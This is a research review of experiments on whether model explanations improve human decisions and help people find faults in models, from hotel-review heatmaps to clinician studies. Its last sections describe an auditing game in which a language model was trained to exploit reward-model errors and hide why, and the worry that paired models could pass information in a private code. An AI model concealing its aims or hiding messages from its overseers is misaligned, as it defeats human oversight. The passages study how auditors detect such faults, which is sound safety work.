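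We can combine the two approaches by subtracting the value of the time and effort spent using an explanation from the gain in the decision. If reading the shaded map takes time that the hospital values at 0.01 per patient, the first doctor's gain falls from 0.0375 to 0.0275. A simpler explanation that takes less time to read has a measurable advantage, but only if someone uses it. This calculation still leaves out the preference of people who want to understand a model for its own sake, which would need a separate term.

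### Purposes without an agreed score

Hullman and colleagues apply the framework to several uses besides medical decisions, and each requires a debatable choice of utility. For a refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change, they score the gap between the desired and actual decisions on a new application. This score ignores how difficult or expensive the changes would be and whether the applicant could then repay the loan. For a developer who uses explanations to see what a model has learned, the score could reward identifying distinct concepts or improving the model's later performance. Hullman and colleagues find the second option more compelling because it measures a practical benefit.

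They concede that some decisions do not fit. An investor in an unusual start-up can't estimate its chances from past cases, because the point of the investment is that the future will be different. Other choices are so personal that no general score applies. Checking a range of utilities helps when people disagree about how to weigh known outcomes, but not when nobody can say what the outcomes are or learn afterward which choice was right.

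A deeper tension is with the argument from incompleteness, in which Doshi-Velez and Kim held that people need interpretability when they can't write down everything they want from a system. No one can use the decision-theoretic argument to value an explanation until someone has written down what counts as a good result. It therefore works best where, on their account, interpretability is needed least. In the pneumonia case, the lower risk for asthmatic patients was a real pattern under existing care. If an explanation had led doctors to reject it, an evaluator who scored only how well they predicted deaths under that care would have counted this as a loss.

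Hullman and colleagues could reply that the evaluator should have studied the hospital's decision about whether to use the model to allocate care, because a utility function for that decision would include the harm to asthmatic patients. That reply is fair once somebody knows about the asthma fault, but beforehand nobody would have thought to include the harm. An evaluator can partly solve this problem by planting a known fault in a model and scoring whether people find it without being told what to look for. This gives the evaluator a well-defined utility while keeping the search open-ended for the people being tested. Hullman and colleagues outline a similar problem, in which a researcher uses a sparse autoencoder to work out which bias in the training data caused a language model's unwanted behaviour, and scores 1 for naming the right one. They tested a narrower version, in which the only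 question is whether a model learned from toxic comments.

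## Do explanations improve people's decisions in experiments?

Estimating what an ideal agent could gain shows how much an explanation could help, but only experiments can show whether it helps real people. In the standard design, some participants decide alone, others also see the model's prediction, and others see the prediction with an explanation. Comparing the last two groups isolates the explanation's effect. Researchers also need the model's accuracy alone, because if people using the model do worse than the model by itself, the combination may not be worth using.

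Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, took 27 people through these steps for each puzzle, which asked them to choose the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Participants chose the right panel 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing the model's answer. They then saw an explanation, either a heatmap or a paragraph from a language model, and could change their answer again, after which accuracy was 48.8%. Anyone comparing only the unaided and final answers would have credited the explanations with a gain of nearly 12 points, but all of it came from seeing the model's answer.

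The explanations made people more confident in their answers, though the answers did not improve. On a five-point scale, confidence was 3.66 at the start, 3.61 after the prediction and 3.81 after the explanation.

### Trust, preference and guessing the model's output

Asking people whether they trust or like an explanation is easier than measuring their decisions, but the answers can mislead. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier experiments by Buçinca and colleagues. In one, ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well people performed on the same decisions. In the other, the design that helped people most got the worst ratings. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on step-by-step reasoning from language models, including some reasoning into which the researchers had inserted errors.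 Participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed.

In another common test, participants guess what the model will output. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is also a weak substitute by distinguishing between knowing what the model will output, knowing the right answer, and knowing when the model is wrong.

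Chen and colleagues prove within their framework that if people bring no relevant knowledge, an explanation derived from the model can help them predict the model's output but not find the right answer or spot the model's errors. In experiments with a simulated model, people who could not draw on such knowledge agreed with the model more often. People also agreed more when the explanation matched their intuitions, but this improves decisions only if the intuitions are sound.

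### Hotel reviews and random heatmaps

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports an early experiment in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones invented by paid writers. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer. Participants working alone were right 51.1% of the time, close to chance, while a simple linear model was right 87% of the time.

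Some participants saw an explanation without the model's prediction. One kind was a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the most weight in the model, without showing whether each word suggested a genuine or a fake review. It helped only slightly, and Lai and Tan suspect that even this gain came from the practice examples. One participant noticed that a fake practice review was full of "my" and "I" and then looked for the same pattern in other reviews.

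The verdict alone brought accuracy to 61.9%. Adding a heatmap brought it to 72.5%, and adding two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake, brought it to 69.7%. These gains are large, but they are weaker evidence for explanations than they appear, because heatmaps that shaded words at random also raised accuracy in Lai and Tan's experiment. In a reanalysis by Hullman and colleagues, real heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10, similar reviews by 0.08 and random heatmaps by 0.07.

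Random shading says nothing about why the model reached its verdict. It seems to have worked by making people accept the verdict more often. Suppose a model answers a two-way question correctly with probability m, and a person accepts a share t of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. Then

accuracy = m × t + (1 − m) × (1 − t)

Participants shown real heatmaps accepted 78.7% of the verdicts, and the formula gives an accuracy of 71.2% for that acceptance rate. Their actual accuracy was 72.5%, so telling right verdicts from wrong ones added little more than one percentage point. These figures imply that they accepted about 79% of the right verdicts and 74% of the wrong ones.

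Participants accepted 73.4% of verdicts with random heatmaps, fewer than with real ones. Lai and Tan conclude that the real heatmaps conveyed something valuable, but these may just have looked more convincing. Accepting that many more verdicts would by itself raise accuracy by about four points, and in the reanalysis participants were only about three points more accurate with real heatmaps than with random ones.

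Telling participants that the model was about 87% accurate worked at least as well as showing them the heatmap. With that message and no explanation, they scored 74.6%. They would have scored 87% by accepting every one of the model's verdicts. The heatmap helped mostly by getting people to rely on a model that was far more accurate than they were.

How much this helps depends on the model's accuracy. According to the formula, accepting ten more of every hundred verdicts adds 7.4 points of accuracy if the model is right 87% of the time, 2 points if it is right 60% of the time, and nothing if it is right half the time. An explanation that only increases acceptance could therefore look valuable in one experiment and useless in another.

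### When people are as good as the model

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that most studies reporting a benefit from explanations used models that were better than their users. In a house-price study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, people working alone were off by an average of $331,000, people with a model by $232,000, and the model alone by $200,000. The explanations had moved teams closer to the model, but the model alone would have done better than the teams.

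Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and models did about equally well, to see whether explanations could produce complementary performance. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. On the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90%, so they couldn't get it by following the model every time. They also learned the right answer after each case.

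The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Other participants also saw one of several explanations. For reviews, the simplest explanation highlighted the words that most supported the model's answer. Another highlighted evidence for both answers, and an adaptive version did so only when the model was unsure. To test whether better explanations would help, one of the researchers chose the highlights that some participants saw. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote short arguments, using a preparation book for the correct answers.

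When people saw the model's confidence scores but no explanations, the human-model team was more accurate on all three tasks than either people or the model alone. On beer reviews, for instance, unaided people scored 82%, the model 84% and the team 89%. Adding explanations of any kind did not significantly improve on this. Teams shown highlighted evidence for the model's answer scored 88% on beer reviews. On both beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations that supported only the model's answer helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. They increased overreliance, the acceptance of wrong outputs, by enough to cancel the benefit.

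The exception was book reviews, where one-sided explanations improved decisions by about 5% on cases the model got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to be more careful because most of the model's mistakes on books were easy to see. The adaptive explanations made people less willing to accept uncertain answers, as intended. But someone who doubts the model still has to find the right answer, and team accuracy did not improve.

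Participants nevertheless liked the best explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations with expert highlights called the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence. A developer who relied on these ratings would have added the explanations, even though they made no measurable difference to decisions.

In the reanalysis by Hullman and colleagues, the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between 0 and 0.01 on book reviews and between −0.02 and 0 on beer reviews. They argue that this was predictable, because people could already read the reviews well and nearly all the explanations contained almost no information that their judgments lacked. In the hotel task, by contrast, decisions made without an explanation contained only about a fifth of the value that an ideal agent could extract from the text, so an explanation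 could add much more. Hullman and colleagues recommend testing people without explanations first, to find out whether their decisions have room to improve.

That advice is sensible, and following it would have made an experiment on beer reviews unnecessary, but it doesn't fully explain why the hotel explanations worked. The random heatmaps supplied no missing information, yet they produced about 70% of the gain from real ones. The behavioural value measures how much decisions improved, but it doesn't distinguish better judgment from greater compliance. Researchers can separate the two by including a meaningless explanation and by reporting separately how often people accept right and wrong predictions.

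### What 106 experiments found on average

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured people alone, the model alone and the two together. Hullman and colleagues describe it as a review of 370 studies, but 370 is the number of effect sizes, and many experiments contributed several because they had several conditions.

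The results use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, models helped people, but an organization that cared only about the measured outcome would have done better using only the better partner.

Team performance depended heavily on whether the person or the model was better alone. Teams beat both partners when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the model when the model was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface for different tasks, with a model that was 73% accurate. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and teams 69%. On identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and teams 90%. Vaccaro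 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

Neither explanations nor displays of the model's confidence made a significant difference to team performance, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both. This weakens the argument that interpretability is justified because it improves decisions. Nearly half of the effect sizes came from conditions with explanations, so a large and reliable benefit should have been visible.

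The analysis is weaker evidence that explanations never help, because the experiments it compares differ in their tasks, participants and models as well as in whether they offered explanations. Results also varied greatly, so an average near zero could combine cases where explanations helped with cases where they did harm. The experiments by Lai and Tan and by Bansal and colleagues compared people who differed only in what they were shown. They are therefore better evidence about the effect of explanations, but they cover only a few tasks.

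Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that most experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback about the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, human–AI teams did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When people had both, teams tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

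The idea is plausible because someone who sees the right answer after every case can learn, for example, that the model's highlights on sarcastic reviews are unreliable. But only 24 effect sizes combined explanations with feedback, and no experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between experiments could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues themselves call for experiments that vary feedback directly. The results of Bansal and colleagues also give reason for doubt. Their participants received feedback after every case, and the teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, but they did just as well without explanations.

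### Do people use confidence scores well?

The detection-theory argument predicts that people who see how strong the model's evidence is will decide at least as well as people who see only its verdict. Bansal and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since teams with access to the model's confidence scores did better than either the people or the model alone. But no group saw the verdict without the scores, so the experiment can't show how much the scores contributed.

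Cohen and colleagues did include such a group. They split 100 people evenly into five conditions and gave each person ten visual puzzles, six of which the model answered correctly. Unaided participants scored 24.6%, and those who saw the model's answer scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what else they were shown. Participants who also saw the model's probability for every possible answer scored highest, but their lead over the other groups that saw a prediction could easily be due to chance. On LSAT questions, participants scored 47.0% with the probabilities and 48.5% with the prediction alone.

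One reason may be that people don't combine evidence as the theory assumes. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the answers of the puzzle participants who had seen probabilities. The rule accepted the model's answer if its probability was far enough ahead of the runner-up's, and otherwise kept the participant's own answer. This raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, and the participants had all the information they needed to follow such a rule themselves. The researchers made this comparison afterwards and didn't test the rule on a separate group, so the 69.5% may be somewhat too high.

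In the experiment with 27 people, participants also relied too little on the model. They were right only 37% of the time on their own, and the screen showed that the model had been right about 76% of the time. A perfectly rational participant would usually have deferred to it, but participants' accuracy after seeing its answer was below 50%. Each additional point of initial confidence on the five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting answer.

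Lai and Tan found that people misread accuracy figures too. They told some participants, falsely, that their model was about 50% accurate. On a two-way question, that is no better than a coin toss, so a rational person would ignore the model. But these participants accepted more of its predictions than people who saw no accuracy figure. Adding that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times", which means the same thing, lowered acceptance by about 10% and largely removed the effect.

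These findings weaken the detection-theory argument as a prediction about real people, though its mathematics still holds. They also leave open the possibility that explanations help people who use numbers badly, but most experiments have not found that they do.

### Explanations from language models

Language models can explain a prediction in fluent prose, which people find much easier to read than a list of weights. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested whether easier reading leads to better decisions. In the experiment, 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones had superseded by the end of the experiment. Some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

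The explanations made people rely more on the model without meaningfully improving their average accuracy. Acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. Extreme persuasion was no more effective than neutral wording, possibly because people found it unconvincing. It also made them slower. The explanations were not useful even though participants in every group received feedback after each case.

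People may need explanations most when they can't check an answer themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave five groups of 25 people who had finished high school problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. Each participant judged whether a language model's answers to eight problems were right, and half of the answers were. The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from those reported in the paper.

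| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by the same margin, 21 points, whether they saw the model's full reasoning or arguments on both sides. The two groups differed in how readily they accepted answers in general. Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the model's reasoning persuaded people without informing them, but their figures don't support so sharp a contrast. With only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, even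 the advantage over seeing no explanation could be due to chance.

People accepted fewer wrong answers when given two-sided arguments, and this result is still worth following up. It matches the pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, in which highlighting evidence for both answers reduced overreliance. It would matter most where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. A hospital, for example, might prefer two-sided arguments even if both formats led to the same number of correct judgments.

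### Training explanations on people's decisions

Shu and colleagues, including Hullman, applied the decision-theoretic argument by training a language model to write explanations that lead people to the right decision. Participants had to judge whether a short text was written by a person or a language model. The explanations listed things to look for, such as "neatly balanced emotional contrasts", without giving the answer.

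The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who saw ordinary explanations from leading language models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time. The researchers next trained a small network to predict, from a text and an explanation, how likely a person was to answer "human" or "AI". They then had a language model write many explanations and rewarded it for those that the network predicted would make people more likely to answer correctly.

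In a new experiment with 1,277 people, estimated accuracy was 50.2% for participants who saw only the text and 63.8% for those who saw the new explanations. With explanations from other training methods, it was at most 55.2%. One of these methods rewarded explanations that people said they preferred, and it did no better than the rest, which is further evidence against judging explanations by preference. The new method also worked for guessing a US politician's party from a speech, raising accuracy from 50.7% to 61.7%.

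The most accurate alternative used the same procedure but replaced the human decisions with those of a language model playing a participant. With the ordinary explanations, the simulated participants were right 76.4% of the time, while real people had done little better or worse than chance. Researchers who test explanations on simulated users could therefore greatly overestimate how much the explanations help real people.

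These are some of the largest gains that any controlled experiment has found from explanations, but the explanations may have worked by indirectly telling people the answer. Ordinary explanations tended to point out human-sounding features even in texts that a language model had written. After training, 81% of the explanations for such texts pointed to features that suggest AI authorship. A reader who always went along with the explanation would have caught about 81% of the AI-written texts, while participants caught 61%. No group was shown the model's verdict directly, so the experiment doesn't show that the explanations helped more than the verdict alone would have.

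### Do explanations have to be checkable?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed in 2024 that explanations help decisions only when they let people verify the model's recommendation. This would account for many of the disappointing results. A heatmap over a hotel review shows which words influenced the model, but nobody can use it to confirm that the review is fake. By contrast, if a model says that a contract forbids subletting and quotes the clause, a tenant can check the claim by reading the clause.

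Hullman and colleagues reject this as a general rule. They argue that being able to verify an answer matters only to the extent that the explanation itself reveals the true state, and that an explanation can help in other ways. For example, a doctor might learn from an explanation that the model is generally unreliable. That would not verify or refute any particular diagnosis, but she would give more weight to what she knows from examining the patient.

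They are right about the strict claim. In the hotel experiment, even random heatmaps improved decisions, though they couldn't help people check the answer. But those participants still did much worse than the model alone. Fok and Weld were concerned with complementary performance, which requires people to overrule the model rightly more often than wrongly. Greater compliance can't achieve that, so people need some way to recognize the model's mistakes. Checking the answer is the most direct way, but not the only one. Bansal and colleagues' participants beat both the model and unaided people using only confidence scores and their own reading of the case.

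The best recent evidence that explanations can help people catch mistakes comes from Cohen and colleagues' experiment on LSAT questions. It had 80 participants, 20 in each group, and used a model that answered 60% of the questions correctly.

| Shown to participants | Accepted right predictions | Corrected wrong predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
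| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations led people to accept more of the right predictions and correct more of the wrong ones. Greater compliance alone wouldn't do both. The team also beat the model by more than 12 points, but the experiment doesn't establish complementary performance because nobody worked alone. The groups were small, though the difference in accuracy between this group and every other was statistically significant.

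Checkability may partly explain this result, because a reader can compare an argument about a short passage with the passage itself. But people can also check a claim about shapes in a visual puzzle, and participants who read a language model's explanations of those puzzles corrected only 16.2% of its mistakes, the lowest rate of any group that saw predictions. Expert explanations of the LSAT questions were presumably as checkable as the language model's, yet they helped much less. People may need explanations that are easy to check and take a form that suits the task, but no one has yet shown how to tell in advance which explanations those are. Even in the most successful LSAT group, participants failed to correct more than half of the model's wrong answers.

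## Does interpretability help people find a model's faults?

The people in those experiments usually had a few minutes to decide whether to accept one answer. An engineer deciding whether a hospital should use a model can study it for weeks, and finding one fault may protect every later patient. According to the fault-finding argument, she should look inside the model as well as test its outputs.

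Tests can miss a fault because it is rare. If a fault appears in a share p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen test cases all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A thousand tests will miss a fault that affects one case in 10,000 about 90% of the time, and 30,000 tests will miss it about 5% of the time. But more tests don't help if the test cases leave out the conditions that cause the fault, or if the tester counts the faulty output as correct. Suppose a model detects arthritis by recognizing the tag that one hospital prints on its X-rays, and that hospital treats most of the arthritis patients. The model will score well on any number of images from the same hospitals and fail at a hospital that prints no tag. Someone who could see that the model was using the tag would know in advance that it would fail there.

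The argument that interpretability helps people find a model's faults holds only if the method correctly describes the reasons for the model's outputs and the person using it can recognize a bad reason. The method also has to help her find faults that she would have missed if she had spent the same time testing the model.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the full history of the pneumonia model that assigned asthmatic patients a lower risk of death. In the mid-1990s, several institutions tried using machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. A less accurate method that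 produced readable rules learned that asthma lowered the risk, because doctors had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care.

The researchers found the fault by reading the rules and inferred that the neural networks must have learned it too. They knew several ways to repair a network, such as leaving asthma out of the data, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need repair. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but people could see and change its weight on asthma.

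Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model, with curves for single variables and terms for a few pairs, to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Asthma still lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these other conditions also received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate led them to notice that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever compiled the data had entered normal rates as zero.

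Nobody was looking for these patterns, which is what we would expect if interpretability helps people find faults. But nobody gave a second team the same amount of time to test a neural network. There were only 46 variables, so a tester could have switched each yes-or-no variable on and off, including asthma and chest pain, and listed the ones that lowered the predicted risk. The readable model has a clearer advantage in repairing faults. A doctor can delete or redraw the asthma term and see that the rest of the formula stays the same. She still has to guess the right value, because the records mostly show what happens to asthmatic patients in intensive care.

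*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a similar pattern in a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicts deaths in intensive care from a very large set of variables. Examining the model showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. Using this pattern would improve the model's score on records from the same hospital, but its predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed.

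### Looking for a cue that nobody has named

An engineer can't learn much about an image model by changing one pixel at a time, so she is more likely to need an explanation method. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such methods would help her find a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one class, and trained networks on the altered images.

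To test whether a network had learned the cue, the researchers added it to images the network had placed in other classes. They called the network faulty if this moved more than 85% of those images into the cue's class, and sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

Adebayo and colleagues tested methods for detecting when an image classifier relies on a cue it should ignore, such as a tag, stripes or blur. They tried saliency maps, rankings of the training images that most influenced an output, and TCAV, which measures how much a user-chosen concept affects the output. When they knew the cue and examined images that contained it, saliency maps and TCAV could reveal a tag or stripes but struggled with blur. When they examined only images without the cue, as an engineer unaware of it might, no method reliably indicated that the network was faulty.

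The saliency maps also produced false alarms. For images that all contained the tag, the table shows the average similarity between a network's map and an ideal map that marks only the tag. A similarity of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Images | Type of saliency map | Network relies on tag | Network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Simple gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
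| Knees | Simple gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Simple gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the simplest maps matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored the tag than when it used it. An engineer who sees the tag highlighted therefore learns little about whether the network uses it.

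False alarms matter more when faults are uncommon. Suppose 5 of 100 networks rely on a tag, and a method flags 80% of these faulty networks and 40% of the sound ones. It will flag 4 faulty networks and 38 sound ones, so about nine in ten alarms will be false.

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a tag in its images can check without an explanation, by adding the tag to some images and counting how often the output changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did. Explanations would be most useful to an engineer who doesn't yet suspect the tag, but they performed worst in that case.

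Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
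|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the cues and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when people don't know what to look for. That conclusion is fair if the question is whether people would stop a faulty model from going into use, since a rating of 3 is neutral. But it slightly understates the results. Among people who weren't told about the cues, those who saw saliency maps or TCAV scores rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while those who saw no explanation rated the two the same.

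Other researchers are more hopeful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective. Specialists have also found natural shortcuts in image models. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps and other post hoc methods to examine models that detected COVID-19 in X-rays, and concluded that the models relied on shortcuts instead of medical signs. Such successes are evidence that the methods can work, but they don't show how often specialists examined a faulty model and missed the fault.

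### Biased models at the bedside

Some regulators hope that clinicians will catch the faults in the models they use. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

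The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two patients without a model, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the areas of the X-ray that most affected each prediction.

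One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted the bones, whose density indicates age, rather than the lungs. The heatmaps correctly explained the model's prediction, and a clinician who understood them had good reason to ignore that prediction.

Participants were right 73.0% of the time without a model. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

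| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2). They may have removed more than half of the harm or slightly increased it, but they almost certainly didn't remove all of it.

This is strong evidence against relying on busy clinicians to notice a model's faults from heatmaps. It is less informative about auditors, because Jabbour and colleagues asked participants to diagnose patients, not to judge the model, and showed each participant only three biased predictions. An auditor who compared several hundred heatmaps might well notice that the model kept responding to bones. But the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment did have an auditor's task, and few of them were confident enough to reject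 the faulty model.

### A planted objective in a language model

A language model's fault may be an aim it has learned to conceal. Researchers use auditing games to study how to find such aims. One team plants a fault in a model, and people who don't know what it is try to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran one of these games with teams in 2025, using a model from Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reuses the design and describes it in detail.

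Developers usually train a language model partly on scores from a second model, called a reward model, which may reward bad habits by mistake. To plant the objective, the researchers trained a model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and marking down advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these mistakes and conceal why. An auditor who notices chocolate in every recipe has found only a symptom, and to win she has to discover that the model is exploiting known errors in reward models.

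Some auditors won earlier versions of the game with the help of interpretability tools. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), those tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training documents that had caused it. One tool was the sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many features. Bricken and colleagues found that automated auditors succeeded when the sparse autoencoder's training data included the invented documents, and failed when those documents were left out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the tool may have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data. If so, it would be of little use when the documents behind a fault are rare, or when no particular documents caused it.

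Hullman and colleagues measured the benefit of sparse-autoencoder features in a much simpler audit. They trained one network on data that included toxic online comments and another on data without them. A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for human auditors. For each input, it saw one to five of a network's most important features and had to say whether that network had learned from toxic comments. One or two features made no difference to its accuracy, three raised it by 0.02 and five by 0.04.

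An ideal agent could have got nearly everything it needed from three features, but the stand-in for a human auditor mostly failed to use them. People might do better or worse. In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, simulated participants were right far more often than real ones, so the stand-in's small gain is not a reliable guide to what human auditors would achieve. The task was also easier than a real audit in one important way, because the question told the auditor which fault to look for.

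### Describing a network's activity in words

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, avoid the labour of interpreting thousands of separate features. As a language model reads text, each of its layers turns every word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe an activation in a few short passages of English. They train a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The measure of success is

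fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation ÷ variance of activations)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The versions in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This kind of training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the numbers, even if they are false or unreadable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that only looked like English. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

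The researchers also checked whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the edited text back into numbers and adjusted the model's activity to match. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, although some of the verses made little sense.

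In the auditing game, the auditor was a language model that could question the faulty model as well as use the tools. Anthropic reports that the auditor found the planted objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method and less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. The auditor had no access in either case to the training data used to plant the objective, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained the method only on generic text. This is the best controlled evidence that looking inside a language model can reveal something that questioning it usually misses.

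A success rate of 13% can still be useful because an auditor can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 75%, compared with 26% at a success rate of 3%, though somebody would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

The researchers also had advantages that an ordinary auditor would lack. They applied the method to a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for errors in reward models. When they used a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned the model's individual habits but not the objective behind them. Someone looking for an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They did this because the old rules had undercounted such evidence, but the change probably favoured their method.

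When the auditor could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, a plain search often found them almost immediately, and the new method didn't help. When the auditor could search all the training data, it mostly looked in the wrong part, and the new method raised its success rate. Interpretability therefore helps most when the developer no longer has the relevant data or the auditor doesn't know where to look.

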